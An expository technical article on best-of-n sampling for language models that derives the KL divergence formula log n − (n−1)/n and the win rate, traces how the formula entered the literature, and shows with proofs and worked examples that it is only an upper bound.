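# Closed-form KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n sampling

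## What is best-of-n sampling, and what do KL divergence and win rate measure?

Best-of-n sampling gets better responses from a language model without training it further. For a given prompt, the model writes n responses independently, a reward function scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The method needs only a reward function, but it takes n times as much computation as ordinary sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists some of its uses: Llama 2's developers trained it further on responses chosen this way, researchers on test-time computation treat the method as a strong baseline, and others have used it to get past models' safeguards.

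Much of the literature describes the effect of best-of-n sampling with two formulas. The KL divergence between the distribution of the selected responses and the model's original distribution is log n − (n−1)/n. It measures how far the method has moved the model. The win rate, the share of comparisons in which a selected response beats an ordinary one, is n/(n+1). Both formulas follow from one fact about the largest of n random numbers and are exact only under conditions on the model and the reward function.

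### The procedure and the distribution it creates

An early description comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose researchers drew N summaries of a text from a model, scored them with a reward model (a second model that predicts human judgements of quality) and took the summary with the highest score. In general the steps are these:

1. Fix a prompt.
2. Draw n responses independently from the base policy. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the base policy is the one that belongs to the original model. Many papers call it the reference policy.
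3. Compute the reward of each response.
4. Keep the response with the highest reward, and settle any tie by some rule, such as a random choice.

Only the order of the rewards matters in step 4. Doubling every reward, or applying any other increasing function to it, leaves the choice unchanged.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-n sampling. The name "rejection sampling" is confusing because it refers to a different method in statistics. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, statistical rejection sampling starts from a target distribution and accepts each draw with a probability that makes the accepted draws follow that target. Best-of-n starts from a reward function and a number n, without specifying the output distribution in advance.

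That distribution is the best-of-n policy. Beirami and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has two equally likely responses, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. With n = 1 the best-of-n policy is the base policy. The better response has probability 3/4 with n = 2 and 15/16 with n = 4, though the model's weights do not change.

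Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, because it can return a response only if that response is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the response's base probability. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this bound to control how much selection can amplify a reward model's errors.

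### KL divergence as a measure of drift

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions. For the best-of-n policy and the base policy it is

KL = Σ (best-of-n probability of y) × log(best-of-n probability of y / base probability of y),

where the sum runs over all responses y and log is the natural logarithm. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the responses that the best-of-n policy produces. The unit is the nat.

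In the two-response model with n = 2, the better response's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the worse one's falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the KL divergence is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5 = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats. Individual terms can be negative, as the second is here, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the distributions also matters, and averaging over the base policy's responses instead would give 0.144 nats. As n grows in this example, the better response's probability approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats.

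OpenAI interprets KL divergence by considering a procedure that samples from a model until it gets a response in a chosen set. The KL divergence of the result from the original model is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability under that model. One nat therefore corresponds to restricting the model to responses it would normally give 37% of the time, and 10 nats to responses it would give about once in 22,000 samples.

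A small KL divergence from the base policy is desirable because a reward function captures a target such as helpfulness but little of what else the model already does well. Beirami and colleagues take a small KL divergence to imply that the base policy's capabilities are largely preserved. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on a reward, maximises the reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. *InfAlign* (2024) explains that penalty as a means of preserving the starting model's core capabilities. According to *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), researchers therefore commonly compare methods by plotting the reward they reach against their KL divergence.

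KL divergence is also used to measure how strongly a procedure has optimized its reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) selected responses with a small reward model and judged them with a larger one that stood in for human preferences. The judged quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. They tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000, where the standard formula gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

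In the same experiments, reinforcement learning reached its best quality, and then overshot it, at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A change to the model that is unrelated to the reward raises the KL divergence without improving anything, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour considerably and add few nats. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found large differences in response length that their estimates of KL divergence did not reflect. KL divergence is a more reliable measure within a single method such as best-of-n, where Gao and colleagues saw clean trends.

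### Win rate

The win rate is the probability that a response from the best-of-n policy has a higher reward than an independent response from the base policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. The base policy itself has a win rate of 0.5.

The win rate has an advantage over the average reward when a reward model learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, as most do. Such comparisons determine only the order of the rewards. Gui and colleagues observe that the reward is therefore determined only up to an increasing transformation, and that its average changes with the transformation. The win rate stays the same because it depends only on the order.

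In the two-response model with n = 2, the selected response is the better one with probability 3/4 and the worse one with probability 1/4. Against a fresh response, the better one wins half the time and ties half the time, so it scores 3/4 on average, counting a tie as half a win. The worse one never wins and ties half the time, so it scores 1/4 on average. The win rate is therefore 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625.

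The win rate in this example depends heavily on how ties are counted. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which would give 0.875, while counting only strict wins gives 0.375. Beirami and colleagues, like Sriraman and Block, count a tie as half a win.

This win rate uses the same reward function to select the response and to decide the comparison. It is a different quantity from a win rate based on human raters or measured against another model's responses. Sriraman and Block use a learned reward to select responses and a true reward to compare them. In their analysis, a large n can lower the true win rate because selection favors responses on which the two rewards disagree.

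### The reward quantile and the largest of n uniform numbers

Only the order of the rewards matters, so we can replace each reward with the response's reward quantile, the share of base-policy responses that score no higher. A response with quantile 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of base-policy responses.

Suppose for now that no single response has noticeable probability and that no two responses have the same reward. Then the quantile of a response drawn from the base policy is uniform on [0,1]. This is because the draws with quantile at most u are the lowest-scoring fraction u of all draws, so the probability of getting one of them is u. A response's quantile is also its chance of beating a new response from the base policy, so the win rate of any policy is the average quantile of its responses.

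Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest reward, which is also the one with the highest quantile. The quantile of the selected response is therefore the largest of n independent uniform numbers.

When n = 2, the quantiles of the two draws are the coordinates of a uniformly random point in a unit square. The selected response has the larger quantile, which is at most u exactly when both quantiles are, so that the point lies in a smaller square with sides of length u. That square has area u², so the larger quantile has distribution function u² and density 2u, the derivative. The selected response therefore falls in the lower half of the base policy's range with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, and in the top tenth with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 instead of 0.1.

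For general n, the chance that all n independent numbers are at most u is u^n, so the largest has distribution function u^n and density n·u^(n−1).

A base draw has density 1 at every quantile, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u. Gui and colleagues write the best-of-n policy in just this form, as the base probability times the factor. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses the same density to express the average best-of-n reward as a weighted average of the rewards at each quantile. The factor is n for the very best responses and falls towards 0 for the worst. Some values that follow from the two formulas:

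| n | Quantile above which a response becomes more likely | Chance that the selected response is in the top 10% | Chance that it is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 34% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 0.83 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 99.9% | 47% |

### Repeated draws and ties

The uniform distribution is an idealisation. It can fail because text is discrete, so each response a language model can produce has positive probability and may be sampled more than once. It can also fail because different responses may receive the same reward.

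How often draws repeat depends on the base policy. A model has few likely answers to a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", an example from Beirami and colleagues. If one answer has probability 0.6, two draws both give that answer 36% of the time, and the selection step then has nothing to choose between. The collision probability measures this tendency to repeat. It is the probability that two independent base draws are the same response, which equals the sum of the squared response probabilities. It is 0.5 for two equally likely responses and 0.001 for a thousand. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the chance of any repetition is at most n(n−1)/2 times the collision probability. With n = 64 and a collision probability of one in a million, this bound is 0.2%. With a thousand equally likely responses, 64 draws contain a repetition about 87% of the time.

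Gui and colleagues show geometrically how the collision probability arises. When the responses are discrete, the distribution function of the quantile is a staircase below the straight line for the uniform distribution. Each response has one step, whose width is the response's probability. Each step leaves a triangle between the staircase and the line, and the areas of these triangles add up to half the collision probability.

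Ties are a property of the reward function and occur when two different responses have exactly the same reward. All responses with the same reward form a reward level, and their total probability under the base policy is the level mass. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct solution of a mathematics problem and 0 to a wrong one, and a model is right 30% of the time. Even if the model words every solution differently, so that the collision probability is almost zero, there are only two reward levels, with masses 0.7 and 0.3, and a base draw has quantile 0.7 or 1. A reward based on length, which Beirami and colleagues use in one experiment, produces a tie whenever two different responses are equally long.

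A finer reward function removes ties between different responses but not repeated draws, since identical responses to the same prompt have identical rewards. The published conditions differ in which of these problems they exclude. Gui and colleagues exclude both by assuming a continuous base policy and a different reward for every response. Beirami and colleagues also assume different rewards but let a single response have any probability, so repeated draws remain possible. OpenAI asks for a distribution with "no point masses", meaning no single response has positive probability, which by itself still allows ties.

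*BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, gives an exact formula that covers both cases. Let u be the quantile of a response, meaning the probability that a draw scores no higher, and let s be the probability that a draw scores strictly lower, divided by u. The best-of-n probability of the response is its base probability times u^(n−1) times the sum 1 + s + s² + … + s^(n−1). If the level mass is tiny, s is almost 1 and the sum is almost n, so the formula reduces to the earlier factor n·u^(n−1). If the level mass is large, the sum is smaller. For the better response in the two-response model with n = 2, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, as before. Because s depends only on level masses, a thousand rare responses that tie reduce the sum as much as one common response of the same total probability, although *BOND* attributes the sum to collisions among the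 draws.

### One prompt at a time

The reward quantile ranks a response among the responses to the same prompt, and the KL divergence and the win rate compare two distributions of responses to a single prompt. Papers report the average KL divergence and win rate over a set of prompts. Under the idealised assumption, as Gui and colleagues note, both values depend only on n and are the same for every prompt. Averaging therefore does not change them.

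Real prompt sets mix open-ended requests with questions that have one likely answer. Suppose n = 2 and there are two prompts. The model always gives the same response to the first, so best-of-2 changes nothing, and the KL divergence is 0 and the win rate 0.5. The second is open-ended enough for the two standard expressions to hold, so the KL divergence is 0.193 and the win rate 0.667. The averages over the two prompts are 0.097 and 0.583, which don't match the values for either prompt.

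## Where does the formula log n − (n−1)/n come from?

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at reward quantile u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, and a short integral gives the standard formula, log n − (n−1)/n. The derivation makes the idealised assumption that draws never repeat and rewards never tie. Two of the early papers that used the formula left out both the derivation and the assumption.

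### The derivation

1. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses that best-of-n produces, of the logarithm of best-of-n probability divided by base probability. At quantile u that ratio is n·u^(n−1), so KL = E[log(n·u^(n−1))]. Here u is the quantile of the selected response, which itself has density n·u^(n−1) on [0,1].
2. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log(n·u^(n−1)) = log n + (n−1)·log u.
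3. The term log n is a constant, which leaves KL = log n + (n−1)·E[log u].
4. The average of log u under the density n·u^(n−1) is −1/n.
5. Therefore KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Only step 4 takes any work. It requires the integral E[log u] = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du. Since n·u^(n−1) is the derivative of u^n, integration by parts gives E[log u] = [u^n·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^n·(1/u) du. The boundary term is zero at u = 1 because log 1 = 0, and it tends to zero as u → 0 because u^n goes to zero faster than log u goes to minus infinity. The remaining integral is ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 1/n, so E[log u] = −1/n.

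We can also find the average log of the selected response's quantile without integration by parts. If U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then P(U^(1/n) ≤ u) = P(U ≤ u^n) = u^n. This is the distribution function of the largest of n independent uniform numbers, so the selected response's quantile has the same distribution as U^(1/n). The log of U^(1/n) is (log U)/n, and log U averages −1, so the log of the quantile averages −1/n.

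For n = 2 the formula gives log 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 nats, but the model with two equally likely responses has a KL divergence of only 0.131 nats. That model violates the assumption because each response covers half of the quantile scale instead of a single point. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by the average of n·u^(n−1) over its half. This averaging can only reduce the KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound in general, as Beirami and colleagues proved.

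### What the two terms mean

The first term, log n, is the largest log ratio any response can have, because best-of-n makes the very best response n times as likely. If every selected response had this log ratio, the KL divergence would be log n. The second term, (n−1)/n, is the average amount by which the log ratios of selected responses fall short of this maximum.

With n = 4, for instance, the maximum log ratio is 1.386. Half of the selected responses have a quantile below 0.84, where the log ratio is below 0.87. One in sixteen has a quantile below 0.5, where the log ratio is below −0.69, so best-of-n makes these responses less likely than the base policy does. The log ratio averages 0.636 over all selected responses.

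The average shortfall from log n never exceeds 1 nat, however large n becomes. As n grows, the selected response tends to be closer to the top, and the average of log u, which is −1/n, moves closer to 0. But the factor n·u^(n−1) also falls more steeply from its peak, because its logarithm contains log u multiplied by n−1. These two effects almost cancel, since the average shortfall is their product, (n−1)/n. The shortfall varies more for individual responses, and for large n it exceeds 3 nats for about one selected response in twenty.

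OpenAI compares best-of-n to sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of log n. This makes log n a natural first guess, but the comparison is approximate because best-of-n often selects a response from outside the top 1/n. For n = 64, the selected response is in the top 1/64 only about 63% of the time.

The same comparison makes the formula's values easier to interpret. For each value, the last column of the table gives the share of base-policy responses we would have to restrict the model to in order to get the same KL divergence.

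| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL divergence in nats | Restriction with the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 82% of responses |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.636 | 53% |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.875 | 1.204 | 30% |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 1.835 | 16% |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.175 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.909 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 1.000 | 10.002 | 0.0045% |

For large n, the share is about e/n, or 2.7/n. Best-of-1,000 therefore has about the same KL divergence from the base policy as sampling only from the top 0.27% of the base policy's responses.

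Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) to the KL divergence. Going from n = 2 to 4 adds 0.443 nats, going from 8 to 16 adds 0.631, and each doubling after that adds close to 0.69. Once K is more than 2 or 3, reaching a KL divergence of K nats takes about e^(K+1) responses per prompt, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses.

This logarithmic growth restricts best-of-n to small KL divergences. When OpenAI researchers trained a question-answering model called WebGPT in 2021, they stopped reinforcement learning on its largest version at about 12 nats. Best-of-n would need roughly 440,000 answers to each question to reach the same divergence. For this reason, OpenAI calls the logarithmic growth the method's main limitation and uses reinforcement learning when it wants more optimization. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a very local search around the initial policy, and they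 found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps.

### Why neither the model nor the reward appears

The formula depends only on n, so the KL divergence at a given n is the same regardless of the model's size or the reward function's quality.

The formula is the same for every model and reward because its derivation uses only the quantile, which is always uniform under the idealised assumption. The reward determines which responses have high quantiles, but the KL divergence averages over all quantiles and doesn't depend on which response has which quantile. The formula is the KL divergence between the distribution of the largest of n uniform random numbers and the distribution of a single one.

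The formula therefore measures how strongly best-of-n selects but not whether the selection helps. Suppose a reward function assigns every response a fixed random score. Best-of-64 then returns a response of ordinary quality, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is still 3.175 nats. Someone who saw only the outputs and didn't know the scores would notice no difference from the base policy. But because the scores are fixed, best-of-64 makes some responses up to 64 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence measures that change.

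Gao and colleagues relied on this independence in their experiments. They varied the reward model used for selection from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and tried base policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the formula gave the same KL divergence for all of them at a given n. They then described the judged quality R of the selected responses with the curve R = d·(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. For best-of-n, d depends only on n, and is 2.43 at n = 1,000 and 3.16 at n = 60,000. They chose the curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted quality well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This shows that quality is a smooth function of n, but it can't confirm the KL values, because nobody measured them.

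The formula lets researchers compute the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from n alone. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, they have to estimate it by sampling responses and comparing their probabilities under the trained and original models.

### How the formula entered the literature

Beirami and colleagues name six works that claim the formula as an equality. The oldest is *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave it in a footnote to an appendix. They had found that when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, human raters judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the policy trained by reinforcement learning was further from the original model in KL divergence. The footnote says that one can calculate the KL divergence of a best-of-N policy "analytically", but it includes no derivation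 or condition and doesn't mention ties or repeated summaries.

Another appendix of the 2020 paper lists the best-of-N policies whose summaries went into the training data, with N between 8 and 512 and KL divergences between 1.2 and 5.2 nats. These KL values all come from the formula. A neighbouring table lists the policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose KL divergences range from 1.8 to 19.0 nats.

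Two details of that work bear on the formula's assumption. The researchers drew the N summaries at temperature 0.7, which makes a model's likely words likelier and repeated draws more common. The formula then describes the distance from the model at temperature 0.7, which differs from the distance from the same model at its ordinary temperature of 1. They applied best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, to ROUGE as well as to their reward models. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with one written by a person, so two different summaries can easily receive the same score. At N = 2,048 the formula gives 6.6 nats, but with many ties the actual figure would be lower.

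*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) gives a related calculation for predicting the quality of best-of-n answers without repeating the procedure for every n. The method draws N ≥ n answers, sorts them by reward, and weights each one by the share of all groups of n in which it would be the best. With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. From worst to best, the answers are the best in 0, 1, 2 and 3 pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The predicted quality is the weighted average of the answers' scores under a separate reward model.

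In general, the answer ranked i-th from the bottom has weight C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For large N this is approximately n·u^(n−1)/N with u = i/N, and the factor n·u^(n−1) also appears in the derivation of the KL formula. The calculation of average quality doesn't need the idealised assumption, though, because every group of n independent draws is itself a run of best-of-n, even if some of the draws coincide. The weighted average is therefore correct on average for any model.

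OpenAI's 2022 post on Goodhart's law, by Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton, who also helped lead the WebGPT project, combined the two calculations. The post recommends estimating quality with the weighted average and calculating the KL divergence with the formula, so that a single set of samples is enough to plot one against the other for every n. It presents log n − (n−1)/n as exact if the distribution has no point masses. The post's example doesn't meet this condition, because it uses WebGPT, a language model whose responses have positive probability.

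Later in 2022, Gao et al. gave the formula in one sentence of their methods section, citing the 2020 appendix and stating no conditions. Ties were probably rare in their case because both of their reward models produced finely graded scores. Repeated responses were a greater risk, since n went up to 60,000. The other works that Beirami et al. name are Scheurer et al. (2023), Go et al. (2023), and Coste et al. (2024).

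Beirami and colleagues write that Hilton and Gao's derivation implicitly assumes that every response has low probability. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is approximately right as long as n²·δ is much smaller than 1. The criticism is only partly fair, because Hilton and Gao do state a stricter condition in their post, that there are no point masses, which amounts to δ = 0. A language model never satisfies that condition, and they don't say how small a real model's probabilities must be for the formula to be approximately right. The limit depends strongly on n: δ must be well below 1/64 at n = 8 and well below one in 3.6 billion at n = 60,000. Long answers to open-ended questions may meet the second limit, but short answers will not.

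Gui and colleagues replied to this criticism in 2024. They state the formula as an equality and credit it to Hilton and Gao, but they make both parts of the assumption explicit. In a footnote they accept that the actual KL divergence of a language model is smaller, but they consider the difference negligible because a model has a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability. That argument suits the prompts they have in mind, which allow many responses with no dominant one, but not a question with one likely answer.

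More recent work can avoid the question by treating the expression as an upper bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the best-of-n policy with the solution of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. The comparison includes the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy. Earlier papers set this term equal to log n − (n−1)/n, but the proof here uses the formula only as an upper bound, citing the theorem of Beirami and colleagues.

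## Why is the formula only an upper bound, and how far off can it be?

As n grows, the standard formula grows without limit. The KL divergence of best-of-n from a model with finitely many responses does not. Beirami and colleagues demonstrate this with the model that has two equally likely responses. Because best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 2^−n, the KL divergence is exactly

KL = log 2 − h(2^−n).

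Here h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x) is the binary entropy, which measures how unpredictable an event of probability x is. It equals log 2 for a fair coin and falls to zero as the event becomes impossible. The KL divergence is therefore 0 at n = 1 and rises towards log 2, or 0.693 nats, without exceeding it.

| n | Actual KL divergence | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
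| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

At n = 16, the draws miss the better response in one run out of 65,536 on average. Further draws barely change the output distribution, but each doubling of n still adds nearly 0.69 nats to the formula's value.

The example disproves the equality, but a language model usually has far more than two possible responses. To measure the error in more realistic cases, we need the exact probabilities of the best-of-n policy.

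### The exact probabilities of the best-of-n policy

Beirami and colleagues derive these probabilities assuming that each prompt has finitely many possible responses and that no two of them have the same reward. The first assumption holds for any language model with a maximum response length.

Line up the responses from the lowest reward to the highest, and give each one an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its base probability. A response's interval runs from F₋, the share of base-policy responses that score strictly lower, to F, its reward quantile. To sample from the base policy, we can draw a uniform random number and return the response whose interval contains it. To sample from the best-of-n policy, we can draw n uniform numbers and return the response whose interval contains the largest, because intervals further to the right belong to better responses. The largest number is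 at most F with probability F^n and at most F₋ with probability F₋^n. Therefore

best-of-n probability of a response = F^n − F₋^n.

The formula from *BOND* reduces to the same expression when no rewards tie.

For example, suppose three responses, ordered from worst to best, have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and n = 4. The worst response's interval runs from 0 to 0.5, so its best-of-4 probability is 0.5^4 = 0.0625. The middle response gets 0.8^4 − 0.5^4 = 0.347 and the best one 1 − 0.8^4 = 0.590. The KL divergence from the base policy is 0.560 nats, while the standard formula gives 0.636.

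### Proof by averaging

The proof by Beirami and colleagues compares each response's interval with the idealised model, in which the factor n·u^(n−1) takes a different value at every quantile u. The interval runs from a = F₋ to b = F.

1. Best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by (b^n − a^n)/(b − a). This is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the interval, because the integral of n·u^(n−1) from a to b is b^n − a^n. Call the average m.
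2. The response contributes (b^n − a^n)·log m to the KL divergence, which equals (b − a)·m·log m.
3. The function x·log x is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So (b − a)·m·log m is at most the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) from a to b.
4. The intervals together cover everything from 0 to 1. Adding up the contributions shows that the KL divergence is at most the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which is log n − (n−1)/n.

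The inequality comes entirely from step 3. In the idealised model, best-of-n favours the upper end of an interval over the lower end, which adds to the KL divergence. In a real model, every point of the interval stands for the same text, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of the whole interval by a single factor.

When n is 2 or more, n·u^(n−1) varies over every interval, so the inequality is strict. The formula is therefore too high for every model that gives some response a positive probability, which includes every language model. Because the formula never underestimates the KL divergence, a developer who uses it to limit drift from the base policy never exceeds the limit. The same holds for averages over prompts, because the bound applies to each prompt.

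### Proof by data processing

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound without assuming distinct rewards or finitely many responses. The proof relies on the data processing inequality. Applying the same procedure, even a random one, to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

1. Start with an exponential random variable E, with mean 1, and the largest of n independent copies of it. The KL divergence between the two is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. This is the calculation for uniform numbers in another form, because 1 − e^(−E) is uniform on [0,1] and the conversion is reversible.
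2. Convert E into a reward by matching quantiles, so that the median of E becomes the median reward of the base policy, and so on. The conversion preserves order. It therefore turns the largest of the n exponentials into the largest of n rewards, which is the reward of the best-of-n response. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the best-of-n reward and an ordinary reward is at most log n − (n−1)/n.
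3. Convert the reward back into a response. If all rewards differ, each reward identifies its response. If several responses share a reward, draw one of them with the base policy's relative probabilities. A second use of the inequality gives the bound for the responses themselves.

For step 3, Mroueh assumes that the same random conversion from rewards to responses works for both the base policy and the best-of-n policy. This is true if best-of-n breaks ties at random among the tied draws. Breaking ties by content, such as preferring the shorter response, gives a finer ranking of the responses. If that ranking leaves no ties, the proof for distinct rewards applies to it.

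This version also covers models with continuous outputs, such as image generators. For the formula to be exact, the conversion in step 2 must lose no information, and each reward must identify its response. The conversion loses nothing when the reward's distribution function is continuous, meaning that no single reward value has positive probability. Mroueh states the condition for infinitely many responses, but having infinitely many isn't enough. A language model without a length limit has infinitely many possible responses, yet each has positive probability, so the distribution function jumps at each response's reward.

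### The exact gap

The averaging proof is more useful for finding the size of the error, because we can calculate what step 3 discards. For a response with interval from a to b, Beirami and colleagues show that this amount is

g = (b^n − a^n) × D,

where D is itself a KL divergence. It compares the distribution on the interval with density proportional to u^(n−1) to the uniform distribution on the same interval, so it measures how unevenly the idealised factor is spread there. Write p for b^n − a^n and, as in the proof, m for the average factor p/(b − a). Then

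g = (n−1)·(b^n·log b − a^n·log a) + p·(log(n/m) − (n−1)/n).

The gap between the standard formula and the actual KL divergence is the sum of g over all responses. Best-of-n returns a given response with probability b^n − a^n, so the gap is also the average of D over the responses that best-of-n returns.

In the example with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and n = 4, the three responses contribute 0.040, 0.026 and 0.011 nats, which add up to the gap of 0.077. Best-of-4 returns the worst response only 6% of the time, but that response contributes more than half of the gap because its interval is the longest and the factor varies most across it.

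At larger n, the gap depends more on where a common response ranks by reward than on how probable it is. For the lowest-scoring response, a is 0 and the expression simplifies to b^n × (log n − (n−1)/n). Suppose that half of a model's responses to some prompt are one stock refusal, and that the other half are all different and individually rare. If the reward function ranks the refusal lowest, best-of-8 hardly ever returns it, and the gap is 1.204/256, or about 0.005 nats. If the reward function ranks the refusal highest, best-of-8 nearly always returns it, and the gap is 0.532 nats.

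### When the gap is large

A common top-scoring response limits the KL divergence at every n. Let ε be its probability under the base policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of the top response by a larger factor than that of any other, because n·u^(n−1) increases with u. That factor is at most 1/ε, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it is at most log(1/ε). Subtracting this limit from the standard formula gives

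gap ≥ log(n·ε) − (n−1)/n.

In the two-response model, ε is 0.5 and the limit is log 2. With n = 1,000, the bound on the gap is log 500 − 0.999 = 5.216 nats, which matches the actual gap to three decimals.

Beirami and colleagues obtain a slightly different lower bound by keeping only the top response's term in the sum of g. Their bound is positive for every n above 1, whereas the simpler one is useful only when n·ε is above about 2.7. For large n, they describe the gap as log(n·ε) plus terms that grow more slowly than log n. Those terms include a constant of −1, which is substantial at ordinary values of n. For example, with ten equally likely responses and n = 100, log(n·ε) is 2.303 but the actual gap is 1.313.

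Both lower bounds use only the probability of the top response, and they can miss a large gap that comes from elsewhere. One of the models that Beirami and colleagues plot has five responses. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The exact probabilities give these values:

| n | Actual KL divergence | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
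| 1,000 | 1.82 | 5.91 |
| 100,000 | 9.21 | 10.51 |

At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best response, and the KL divergence stays near log 4, or 1.39 nats. It rises again only once n is large enough that the samples regularly include the best response. The gap at n = 100 is 2.2 nats, but the lower bound from the top response is less than a millionth of a nat.

### Equally likely responses

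A model with L equally likely responses, each with a different reward, gives a simple example of when the gap is small. With L = 10 and n = 10, the actual KL divergence is 1.361 nats and the formula gives 1.403, an error of 3%. With n = 100, the actual value is 2.302, just below the limit of log 10, but the formula gives 3.615. Beirami and colleagues plot such models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 responses, and each model's KL divergence levels off around n = L.

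Beirami and colleagues bound the gap but do not approximate it. The approximation derived here holds when n is greater than 2 and much smaller than L.

1. Across a short interval around quantile u, the factor n·u^(n−1) is nearly a straight line. Moving a distance t from the middle of the interval changes it by a fraction of about t·(n−1)/u.
2. The KL divergence of a nearly uniform distribution from the uniform one is about half the average squared fractional deviation. On an interval of length 1/L, the average of t² is 1/(12L²), so D is about (n−1)²/(24·u²·L²).
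3. The gap is the average of D over the responses that best-of-n returns. Their quantiles have density n·u^(n−1), under which 1/u² averages n/(n−2).

Therefore

gap ≈ n(n−1)²/(24(n−2)L²).

For large n, the approximation is close to (n/L)²/24. Even at n = L = 10, it gives 0.042, and the actual gap is 0.041. At n = 10 and L = 100, it gives 0.0004. For n = 2, the average of 1/u² is infinite and the approximation fails, but the gap is only about 0.00006 nats for L = 100.

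When n and L are both large, the gap depends only on their ratio c = n/L. Near the top of the quantile scale, the factor n·u^(n−1) falls off exponentially as u moves away from 1, so D has the same value on every interval that matters. Calculating it gives

gap ≈ log(c/(1 − e^(−c))) − 1 + c/(e^c − 1).

| n/L | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.650 |
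| 10 | 1.303 |
| 100 | 3.605 |

The expression is about c²/24 for small c and about log c − 1 for large c, so the formula is accurate until n approaches the number of responses.

Draws start repeating much earlier than this. 64 draws from a thousand equally likely responses include a repeat about 87% of the time, but the gap is only 0.00017 nats, compared with a formula value of 3.175. The gap is small because a repeat affects the result only if the winning response itself is drawn more than once, which happens in about 3% of runs.

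*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* contains a similar result for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the solution of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Its proof uses a reward function for which the two distributions would be identical if the responses were continuous. With d equally likely responses, the divergence is about n/(8(n−2)d²) for n of 4 or more. It also shrinks in proportion to 1/d², but it barely depends on n when n is large.

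### Upper bounds on the gap

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the collision probability. If no response has a probability above δ, the collision probability is at most δ, so the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. This is why they require n²·δ to be much smaller than 1.

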